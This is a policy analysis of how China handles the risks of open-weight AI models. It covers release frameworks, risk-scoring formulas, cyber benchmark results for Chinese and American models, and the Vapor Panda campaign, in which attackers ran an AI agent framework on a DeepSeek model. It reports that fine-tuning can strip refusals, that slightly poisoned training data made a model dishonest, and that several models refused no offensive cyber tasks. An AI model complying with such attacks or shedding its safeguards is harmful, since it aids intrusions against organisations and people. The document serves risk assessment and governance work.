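Tse and colleagues would apply this only to open models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to risk, so that the rest of the open ecosystem is unaffected. They also think the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors, because of the resources needed to run and fine-tune these models.

### One model's release decision

Suppose a company has trained a large general-purpose model that is excellent at programming and good at biology. It plans to offer the model through an API in March and publish the weights in April. The steps in this hypothetical example follow the framework's order.

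The company first has to establish whether the model is within scope. This model is, because its programming ability is close to the best in the world. A small model for summarising invoices would have been out of scope, so the company could have released it immediately.

Next, the company lists what could go wrong after publication. Tse and colleagues include deliberate tampering, the developer's loss of visibility, and AI-generated content without reliable labels. They also warn that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's refusals, an accident that Chinese discussions of "malicious models" tend to leave out. For example, a school that retrains the model on its own textbooks could weaken the safeguards unintentionally and without noticing.

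The company considers four factors that affect how likely and how severe the harm would be: where people will deploy the model, who might use it to attack, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. It can judge the first fairly well for the API, where it sets the conditions of use, but hardly at all for the published weights, since the same file may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private home.

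The company should test a copy of the model with the refusals removed as well as the original, because one skilled person can remove them and share the result with thousands of others. The tests on non-experts that Xiao recommends should also include such a copy. If non-experts try only the original, the company learns little about what they could do with a copy someone else has modified.

The model might, for example, stay in the green zone for cyber offence but score 55 on a biology test. The yellow line on that test is 60 for a hosted model, and the company has set it at 45 for open weights. The company can launch the API in March with the usual safeguards, but the score is above the yellow line for an open release. It postpones that release, removes some of the most hazardous material from the training data, retrains the model and asks outside biologists to test it again. If the new score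 is 40, the company can publish the weights. If the score stays at 55, it can keep the model on its own servers or publish a weaker one. A result beyond the red line would rule out publication.

The test is a weak measure of risk because multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows, and a high score does not show that a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory. A low score is reassuring only if the test captured the model's full ability. The company also grades its own test, with a launch already scheduled for April. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the Shanghai framework as an example for developers to adopt, which gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule its decision.

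Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control and systemic risks off their list because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes these risks worse. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. Their reading of the evidence is reasonable, but the emergency controls that TC260 recommends against loss of control are harder to rely on when every operator has to install them. The red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt from the Shanghai framework do cover loss of control, so a developer that follows both documents would still have to test for it.

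### Scoring the effect of publication

In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including the prominent Chinese network security expert Fang Binxing, analysed 523 cases of AI risk and sorted them into 28 types. The misuse of open-weight models is not a separate type. The closest types are contaminated fine-tuning, in which an attacker plants harmful behaviour in a model, and the abuse of hosted services.

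Their scoring method can still register the difference that publication makes. An assessor gives each risk five scores from 1 to 9, and two formulas combine them:

- impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

A matrix then turns the two results into a high, medium or low grade. The table applies the formulas, using made-up scores, to one imaginary misuse of a model before and after its developer publishes the weights.

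| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 9 | 9 |
| Affected users | 6 | 6 |
| Reproducibility | 4 | 9 |
| Exploitability | 4 | 7 |
| Discoverability | 5 | 5 |
| **Impact** | **7.8** | **7.8** |
| **Likelihood** | **4.2** | **7.4** |

The possible harm is the same in both columns. Publication makes it more likely, because an attack that works on a downloaded copy keeps working, with no provider to interrupt it. Jia and colleagues put a likelihood of 7.2 in their most frequent band when scoring a case of their own, so 7.4 would belong there too.

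The method has a serious limitation for open models, though. Jia and colleagues justify having only three grades by saying that today's language models still run in controlled environments, where their behaviour and the extent of their effects are predictable. This is a fair description of a hosted chatbot, but not of a model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. They also leave catastrophic risks to separate assessment by specialists, so the scale doesn't cover a model that might help with a biological weapon.

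### CAICT and the industry commitments

CAICT, which is closer to government than any of these authors, recognised the problem early. Its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) warns that flaws or biases in an open-source model, or its improper use, can quickly affect many countries. It adds that governments could write rules for such models fairly easily but would struggle to enforce them because the models circulate worldwide. CAICT proposes a larger role for industry, through joint testing and cross-border cooperation.

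The same report advises organisations to postpone or cancel the deployment of an AI system if it poses a high-priority risk that they cannot soon reduce. This could be the start of a release condition, but deployment means putting a system to use in a particular setting. The advice would keep a hospital that follows it from installing a risky model, but it does not address whether a developer should publish that model for all hospitals to use.

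CAICT (2026) says more bluntly in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that open-source release makes misuse easier. It adds that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open models because the harm arises somewhere along a complicated chain of developers and users. Companies that build on an open model often know little about its data and can only add protection afterwards. Yet most of CAICT's own recommendations for running a model safely, such as access control, identity checks and monitoring, are back-end safeguards. The report sets no condition for publishing weights.

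CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for their help with the report. As with Framework 2.0, the contributors' commercial interests might explain the omission. A simpler explanation is that CAICT wrote the report for all of industry, and most companies use models without publishing any.

In the CISS essay on Chinese practice, Li Qiang, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, relies on CAICT and recommends safety red lines and limits on the deployment of high-risk models. The pages Li cites from CAICT's 2026 report give an American example, OpenAI's policy of deploying only models it rates at medium risk or below. Most of the essay's Chinese examples come from services that companies run themselves. Tencent screens apps, Weibo searches for prohibited tutorials and products, and Douyin stages mock attacks to find weaknesses. These precautions show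 little about how China would handle a dangerous model after release.

The voluntary commitments that CAICT helped to organise also set no conditions on publishing model weights. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI), endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a body that works closely with CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* summarises six pledges: safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety.

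The number of signatories had grown to 22 by January 2026, according to CAICT, and 18 companies had disclosed details of their practices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes a later text that calls for signatories to strengthen their assessment of "risks related to the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". A developer could take that as a reason to test a model for misuse before publishing it, but the wording does not specifically require this of open models. Concordia AI notes that the international commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, which three Chinese companies signed, put more emphasis on risk thresholds. Both sets of commitments are voluntary.

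The China AI Safety and Development Association would be an obvious place to agree on common release conditions, since Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT are all founding members. Its founders announced it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In its account of the launch, Concordia AI mentions international dialogue and the pooling of expertise, but not open release. It also does not specify what the association may do inside China, how it relates to the government, or whether it can test models itself.

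## What tests and incidents show about misuse

To apply any release condition, a developer has to know what a model can do and how easily people can get past its refusals. Testers in China, Britain and the United States have measured both for several Chinese open-weight models, and security companies have described attackers who used such models.

People often confuse three claims about this evidence: that the models' safeguards are weak as released, that users can train the safeguards away, and that open release adds harm beyond what people can already do with closed models and a search engine. One can be true when another is false. A model with no safeguards adds little harm if it only provides information that a search would turn up. If an afternoon of retraining can remove a model's safeguards, its release can add a lot of harm even when those safeguards are excellent.

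### Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber tests

For their February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues had ten models try to break into computers on simulated networks. Their benchmark, PACEbench, has 32 environments of four kinds:

- A: 17 have a single machine with a known vulnerability.
- B: Seven have several machines, often including some without a vulnerability, so the model has to find a target first.
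- C: Five require the model to get into one machine and continue from there to others.
- D: Three protect the vulnerable application with an up-to-date firewall.

Each model had up to five attempts at each environment. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D, where each letter is the model's score on that kind of environment. Z.AI's GLM-4.7, for example, scored 0.41 on A, 0.21 on B, 0.067 on C and 0 on D, for an overall score of about 0.17.

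| Model | Weights | Overall score | Score without firewall successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.335 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 0.280 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-max | Closed | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | Closed | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Closed | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Open | 0.153 | 0.086 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Open | 0.075 | 0.075 |
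| Kimi-K2 | Open | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The last column corrects for a contradiction in Liu and colleagues' paper, which says that no model got past a firewall, although its results show one success in three for three models. Removing those successes leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts MiniMax's score by almost half. The paper also names Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 scored lower.

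The best open-weight model scored half as high as the best closed one. But the closed models' scores varied so widely that closed weights alone are a poor guide to ability. The open-weight GLM-4.7 scored slightly higher than Google's closed Gemini-3-Pro, and Grok-4, also closed, came last. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-max scored higher than every open-weight model in the test.

Liu and colleagues also summarise tests on shorter hacking puzzles. The models quickly solved the easy and medium-difficulty puzzles but failed those that required lengthy planning, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake. In PACEbench, no model completed the hardest attack, which spanned two connected networks.

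These scores are weaker evidence about misuse than they seem. A model succeeds by finding a hidden piece of text, so the scores don't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt. The instructions also described the model as a specialist in security testing, and safeguards may well allow such requests. Liu and colleagues tested the models as their developers had supplied them, so the results don't show what a retrained copy would do. The tests ended in January 2026, and Chinese developers have released much stronger models since.

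### Kimi K3 and the newer GLM models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July and has since done so, as TechInformed reports, but the testers used the model through a hosted service.

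One of the two tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in cyber tasks a month earlier. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage in any task, while the most capable American models reached it in an average of 20.

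The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

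With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. So the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete such an attack but gives little idea of how often it would.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Their simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate route to the goal, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

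Open models seem to trail closed ones by several months on cyber tasks. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found it about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, which makes the gap about four months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag at four to seven months.

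The gap may have narrowed with GLM-5.3, which Z.AI trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench. Z.AI published these scores itself, and the ranking could depend on whether the American models had their safeguards switched on, because a refusal usually counts as a failure in this kind of test.

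Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was a brief version of the staged access that Xiao Qian recommends. Two weeks may be enough to find an alarming ability, but it gives the rest of the world very little time to repair its software. Findings about GLM-5.3 also may not apply to later releases, since some Chinese developers reduced their models' cyber abilities towards the end of the year.

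### Safeguards as released

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, even without retraining. Moonshot had not yet published the weights and could still have filtered requests or closed accounts, so openness can't explain the weakness. Moonshot had either not trained the model to refuse such requests or not trained it well enough, and the hosted service did not make up for that.

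SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got a similar result with GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. CAISI reported a milder result on biology, finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than American models did.

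A refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. Benchmark tasks often read like exercises, and a model that completes one might still refuse a blunt request for help with a crime. But a refusal rate of zero is hard to explain by the wording of the tasks alone, especially since Claude refused tasks from the same evaluation.

When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Someone planning a break-in may therefore get more help from a weaker model that always cooperates than from one that scores much higher but keeps refusing.

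Closed models are not reliably safe either. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) that biological safeguards failed widely across 14 open and closed models. Weak safeguards are well documented for the leading Chinese open-weight models, at least in cyber tasks. The American companies' safeguards stop more requests, but people still get past them.

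### Removing safeguards by further training

There is also good technical evidence that users can remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which malicious fine-tuning made open-weight models usable for dangerous purposes. CAISI found that people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, and UK AISI considers the removal of safeguards one of the permanent consequences of releasing weights.

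Liu and colleagues provide some indirect Chinese evidence. They found that when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were flawed, a model could become dishonest in subjects unrelated to those examples. Dishonesty is a different fault from failing to refuse a harmful request, but the experiment shows that a little bad data can disturb behaviour a developer has trained into a model. This could easily happen to a company that failed to check its data.

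None of these tests compares how much work it takes to remove each Chinese model's refusals by retraining it. A developer that made refusals harder to remove would not score any better on them, and a regulator could not use the scores to tell strong safeguards from weak ones.

Retraining may also matter less now than the phrase "malicious models" in Framework 2.0 suggests. A person who wants help with a cyberattack has little reason to retrain a model that already agrees to help. Retraining would matter more if Chinese developers trained their models to refuse more often.

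### The Vapor Panda attacks

On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike, an American security company, described a campaign by a hacking group that it links to China and calls Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) summarises the findings. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American makers of semiconductors and defence equipment.

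CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of these organisations, where they installed a backdoor (a hidden way back in). The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026) uses a figure that CrowdStrike gave to the news site CyberScoop. The 140 targets include break-ins that the company infers with only moderate confidence, but that figure is the better guess at the campaign's reach.

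The attackers used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. They ran it mainly with a DeepSeek model, alongside a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person chose the targets and gave the agents instructions in Chinese when they reached a decision point. To attack one Greek government body, the operator also supplied authentication keys from a 2022 copy of its mail directory, and the agents used them to get into mailboxes.

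The agents mainly made the hacking faster. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told CyberScoop that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike's researchers, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, think one operator can now try more techniques on more targets at once than would be feasible by hand.

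Public reporting has not established whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used a hosted service. After a briefing by Meyers in November, Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reported that the group "may" have cut its costs by running models on its own machines. The choice of software doesn't settle the question. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or to any service with an interface like OpenAI's, which a private server can also provide.

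The expense fits either explanation. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of input. At a hypothetical but plausible price of 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost $420, or $84,000 if all 200 targets each needed as much. A government-backed group could pay a provider that amount, but it could also save money by running the model itself on rented computers.

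If the group used DeepSeek's own service, the company could in principle have noticed the traffic and closed the accounts, so the campaign is evidence of poor monitoring. If the group ran a downloaded copy, the campaign shows how developers give up control over their models when they publish the weights. Neither Korea JoongAng Daily nor iTnews mentions any retraining, so the campaign supports the general worry about misuse of Chinese models but not, so far, the Framework's specific warning about malicious training.

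A few days later, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a smaller campaign that may be a clearer case of a self-hosted model. Chinese-speaking attackers manually broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, waited two weeks and then installed an AI-directed tool, which took three to four days to gain control of the main administrator accounts. Help Net Security reports that the language model ran on the attackers' own server. If that is accurate, they had the weights, but the server may only have run the program that sent requests to a model elsewhere.

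### How much harm openness adds

A count of attacks that used DeepSeek overstates the harm from openness, because some of the attackers would have succeeded without an open-weight model. If 100 groups use open-weight models and 80 of them would do just as well with a closed one, ending open releases would hinder at most 20 groups. None of the tests or incident reports above measures how many groups would do just as well with a closed model.

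NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that, according to researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research company, DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well, cost little to run, can be customised and have weak cyber safeguards. The hackers also want Western models, but the safeguards on those take much more effort to bypass. At the time, TeamT5 had recorded no incident with Kimi K3, the most capable open-weight model, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. This is consistent with the view of Tse and colleagues that misuse of the largest models requires substantial resources.

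Only part of DeepSeek's appeal to hackers depends on its open weights. A closed model from a careless provider could also be cheap and comply with hackers' requests. Hackers do need the weights to customise a model and run it unobserved, but TeamT5's account doesn't show how many rely on this.

Attackers have also used American closed models. CyCraft, another security company, found that a small firm selling hacking software had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. TeamT5 found that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. These attackers got past the models' safeguards or asked for help that did not trigger them, though the providers could still ban the attackers.

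TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began to use AI. Other things may have changed over the same period, and even if AI caused the entire increase, open-weight models would not account for all of it. Open attack software also contributes. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because of its misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate, iTnews reports. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August.

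Webster asks whether anyone with the skills, computers and motive to attack China is held back only because existing open models aren't good enough, and answers "maybe and maybe not". Vapor Panda was a sophisticated group years before it used ARTEX, and AI let it carry out familiar kinds of attack faster and against more victims. This still adds harm, because attackers may find it worthwhile to use an AI agent against organisations too minor to justify a skilled hacker's time. How much of that harm comes from open weights depends on what else the group could have used.

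The strongest argument that open models add harm concerns timing. UK AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Once an open model catches up, attackers can get the same ability without the same safeguards. Defenders also gain, because they can run the open model on their own infrastructure and adapt it for incident response. But a hospital with old software and two technicians may need months to patch flaws that an AI agent can exploit in hours.

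Open release probably adds some harm from cyberattacks, though nobody can yet reliably measure how much. The case is weaker for biological weapons, where the evidence consists mostly of answers to test questions. In the RAND study that Xiao cites, two closed models gave useful guidance, as did the open one. A better test would give similar groups of people an open model, a closed model or only a search engine, and compare how far each group got with a harmless stand-in task. Security companies could also help by stating in each incident report where the model ran and whether the attackers had altered it.

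## Why the state promotes open release despite the risks

Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI in July 2026, ten months after Framework 2.0 warned about "malicious models". Official support for openness long predates that warning, and the reasons for it are both economic and strategic.

### The endorsement in the policy texts

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, made "Open-Source and Open" one of four basic principles in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Under that principle, it asked companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together and share the results. It also wanted civilian and military researchers to exchange technology, so openness had a national security purpose from the start. Elsewhere in the plan, it called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

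The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, calls for cross-border communities and "secure, reliable open-source platforms". It also urges all parties to "clarify and implement the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities", which gives those communities something like a safety duty. The plan doesn't specify who should write the guidelines or what they should contain, so a site that hosts models couldn't tell whether it has to scan uploads for hidden faults, remove copies that don't refuse harmful requests, or do nothing.

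The same passage limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, without defining them. A model that can break into company networks might well count as sensitive. A later point calls for tiered management and for ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that Premier Li Qiang, opening the conference, similarly promoted open-source development and warned that countries must weigh AI's progress against its security risks.

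The most detailed domestic endorsement came in August 2025, when China's State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI Plus" opinions. The State Council addressed them to provincial governments and central ministries, so they set tasks for officials rather than duties for developers. One item, titled "Promote a thriving open-source ecosystem", calls for the "openness of models, tools, and datasets" and encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions and to count such work among staff achievements. The item on security calls for "categorized and graded management" and mentions opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms. It does not mention the misuse of published models, which TC260 and CNCERT/CC warned about the following month.

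Local governments have set their own targets. In December 2025, Shanghai's municipal government set a goal of having one or two internationally influential open-source communities, 100 commercial open-source companies and more than three million developers by 2027. Such targets probably make publication more likely in doubtful cases, because officials can't easily count the crimes that a more cautious release would have prevented, while they can count companies and developers.

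In his keynote at the next World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged countries, in the first of four observations, to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he asked them to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use". At the end, he also asked for better measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not explain what a government should do about a model that is both very useful and dangerous.

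The part about security was meant seriously. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing. She thinks they now give it more prominence because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies adds that "controllable" has long been a vague word in Chinese policy that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is more specific, and she knows of no earlier time when Xi used it specifically about AI.

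### Scarce computing power and domestic chips

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. They also report that the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested under $40 billion.

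Open release helps Chinese developers do more with the chips they have. Outsiders adapt a published model to new languages, compress it or write software that runs it faster, all at their own expense, and the developer can use the best of these ideas in its next model. Webster points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve its customers and train a new model at the same time. Open release eases this problem because other cloud companies run the model for some of its users. For example, a company with 10,000 chips that needs 6,000 to answer requests has 4,000 left for training. If other hosts handled half the requests, it would have 7,000, or 75% more.

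The company loses the income from those users, though. Moonshot, and later Alibaba, have tried to recover some of it by asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Openness also only eases the shortage of computing power, because volunteers can't supply the concentrated computing power needed to train a frontier model from scratch. American companies can study the published improvements too. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, said in January 2026 that the gap with American models might not have narrowed at all.

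Open release also helps China's chipmakers compete with Nvidia. Much of Nvidia's advantage lies in CUDA, the software platform that most AI developers already use. To win customers, a rival chipmaker has to rewrite a model's basic operations, such as matrix multiplication, and tune them for its own hardware. If the model is published, the chipmaker's engineers can run it, find the slow steps and improve them before the first customer arrives, without asking the developer for permission.

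This seems to be happening. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai exhibition where Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren and other Chinese companies displayed clusters of chips, typically labelled as tested or "ready" for leading Chinese models. Such a label shows that a model runs on the chips, but not that it runs cheaply. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Graylin found that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia-class hardware outside China, so domestic chips help mainly with running models.

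Huawei is big enough to get developers' weights through private contracts, so open release matters more to smaller chipmakers, which would otherwise have to negotiate with each developer.

### Running models without a supplier

A ministry that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the model, and may lose access whenever the provider decides. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems but not the third. An agency that has the weights can run the model offline, fine-tune it on classified files, and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt. In May 2026, Gu Lingyun, a Peking University scholar quoted by Cheung and Wang, described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

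This is a good argument for giving the agency a copy, but a weaker one for open release, because the Chinese government could pay for a closed model and install it in military data centres. Open release does more for the thousands of banks, hospitals and county governments that are too small to negotiate such a deal. It therefore also serves the AI Plus targets, under which the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, credits lightweight open models with rapidly lowering the costs of training and use, but cautions that the benefits of openness will not come automatically.

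Publishing model weights has also had a legal advantage abroad. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and had not replaced it by August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei conclude that American regulators would find it hard to stop Chinese models from spreading through sites like Hugging Face. The advantage may not last, since by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing bans on open models based on their country of origin.

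Companies have their own motives, so it is hard to tell how much official encouragement achieves. Z.AI's flagship model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, says DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from an API. He adds that American customers "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese, so a Chinese company has to release its models openly to enter that market at all. ByteDance faces the same national policy and keeps its Doubao models closed. The state seems to be encouraging a practice that suits some companies rather than imposing it on all of them.

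### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. No major Western democracy joined. The founding members include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

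RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem. China's economic planning agency published a related plan on the day of the speech. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, which include sharing open-source ecosystems and, separately, collaborating on safety governance.

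Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago to lend to developing countries before anyone else offered an alternative. WAICO's main resource is access to models, which countries can already download. Zhang Huibin sees a possible benefit for China in return, as he expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it".

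On the technical side, a health ministry might build an assistant on Alibaba's Qwen. Its engineers would learn the Chinese tools, and local suppliers would write compatible software. When the ministry bought its next system, it would ask for the same formats and tests. Each purchase would make switching to an American model more expensive. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees a rare opportunity for Beijing to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack".

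But this argument about influence is hard to reconcile with the one about sovereignty. If holding the weights makes a Chinese ministry independent of its supplier, a Kenyan ministry gains the same independence from China. It can keep using the model after a quarrel with Beijing and retrain it to discuss subjects that Chinese censors forbid. China's influence would have to come through newer versions, cloud services, chips and training. Singapore's national AI programme has built a recent model on Qwen, but that shows only that the programme found the technology useful. Zhang's claim about governance norms is a prediction.

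Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations have not been very successful, though she thinks this offer is more attractive than most. Graylin believes that China intends WAICO to compete with the United Nations' work on AI. He also finds that WAICO's agenda of training and access to computing closely matches the UN's proposals, so the two could end up working together.

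### Equal weight for development and security

An older doctrine allows officials to promote open models and warn about them without feeling that they contradict themselves. In 2014 Xi said, in Webster's translation, that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to placing equal emphasis on development and security. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China (2025) submitted to a United Nations commission that November, calls on every country to follow the same principle.

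The doctrine depends on a broad idea of security. Slow development counts as a security risk because a country that falls behind in AI has to rely on foreign suppliers who can cut it off. Poor security can hold back development, since a disaster caused by a Chinese model could put customers and governments off Chinese technology. So an official who supports open models because they help domestic chipmakers can also claim to be protecting security.

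But the doctrine gives officials no way to settle hard cases. If a model would save Chinese factories a great deal of money but also help criminals shut down hospitals, officials could not use the principle of equal weight to decide how much extra danger the savings justify. The industry ministry could cite the principle to support releasing the model, and the CAC could cite it to support withholding it. Webster calls this an unresolved tension. Several Chinese scholars want to resolve it with a tiered system in which developers would release most models freely and withhold the most sensitive.

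The state's position also depends on which dangers officials have in mind. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and he found comparatively little attention to weapons. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thinks this is beginning to change and points to a growing network of Chinese institutions that test frontier models. Both could be right, since regulators may be slower to change than laboratories. If Graylin is right about the regulators, the misuse that worries foreign governments matters less to Beijing than the phrase "equal emphasis" suggests.

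### Why Beijing had not blocked releases by August 2026

Webster argued on 17 August 2026 that officials must have found the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because the government could have stopped the releases and did not. His four hypotheses about why are inferences based on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts over the previous year, and he does not cite any official who has confirmed them.

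One reason the state promotes open release is that officials are confident of their control at home. A dissident who generates a thousand leaflets with an uncensored model still has to distribute them, and Chinese platforms that reach large audiences verify their users' identities and monitor what they post. This argument is persuasive even for small models that run on a laptop, because their users would still need those platforms to reach a large audience. It gives reason to doubt that the Communist Party will ban open models once dissidents can use them, as foreign commentators often suppose.

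Another reason is that officials consider the cyber risk tolerable so far. China's networks were already very vulnerable to foreign governments, and the United States, the most capable adversary, has better models of its own. A Z.AI engineer made the same point to Cheung and Wang, adding that most other people lack the computing power to threaten China's national security with these models. Z.AI publishes models, so the engineer is not neutral, but officials may well share this opinion.

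This reasoning is mostly about harm to China. An attack on a Greek ministry or a Brazilian hospital would matter mainly for its effect on China's reputation, though Webster thinks a catastrophe traced to a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those over Covid. The Vapor Panda campaign, which became public two months later, is unlikely to have made officials feel less safe at home, since its reported targets were abroad.

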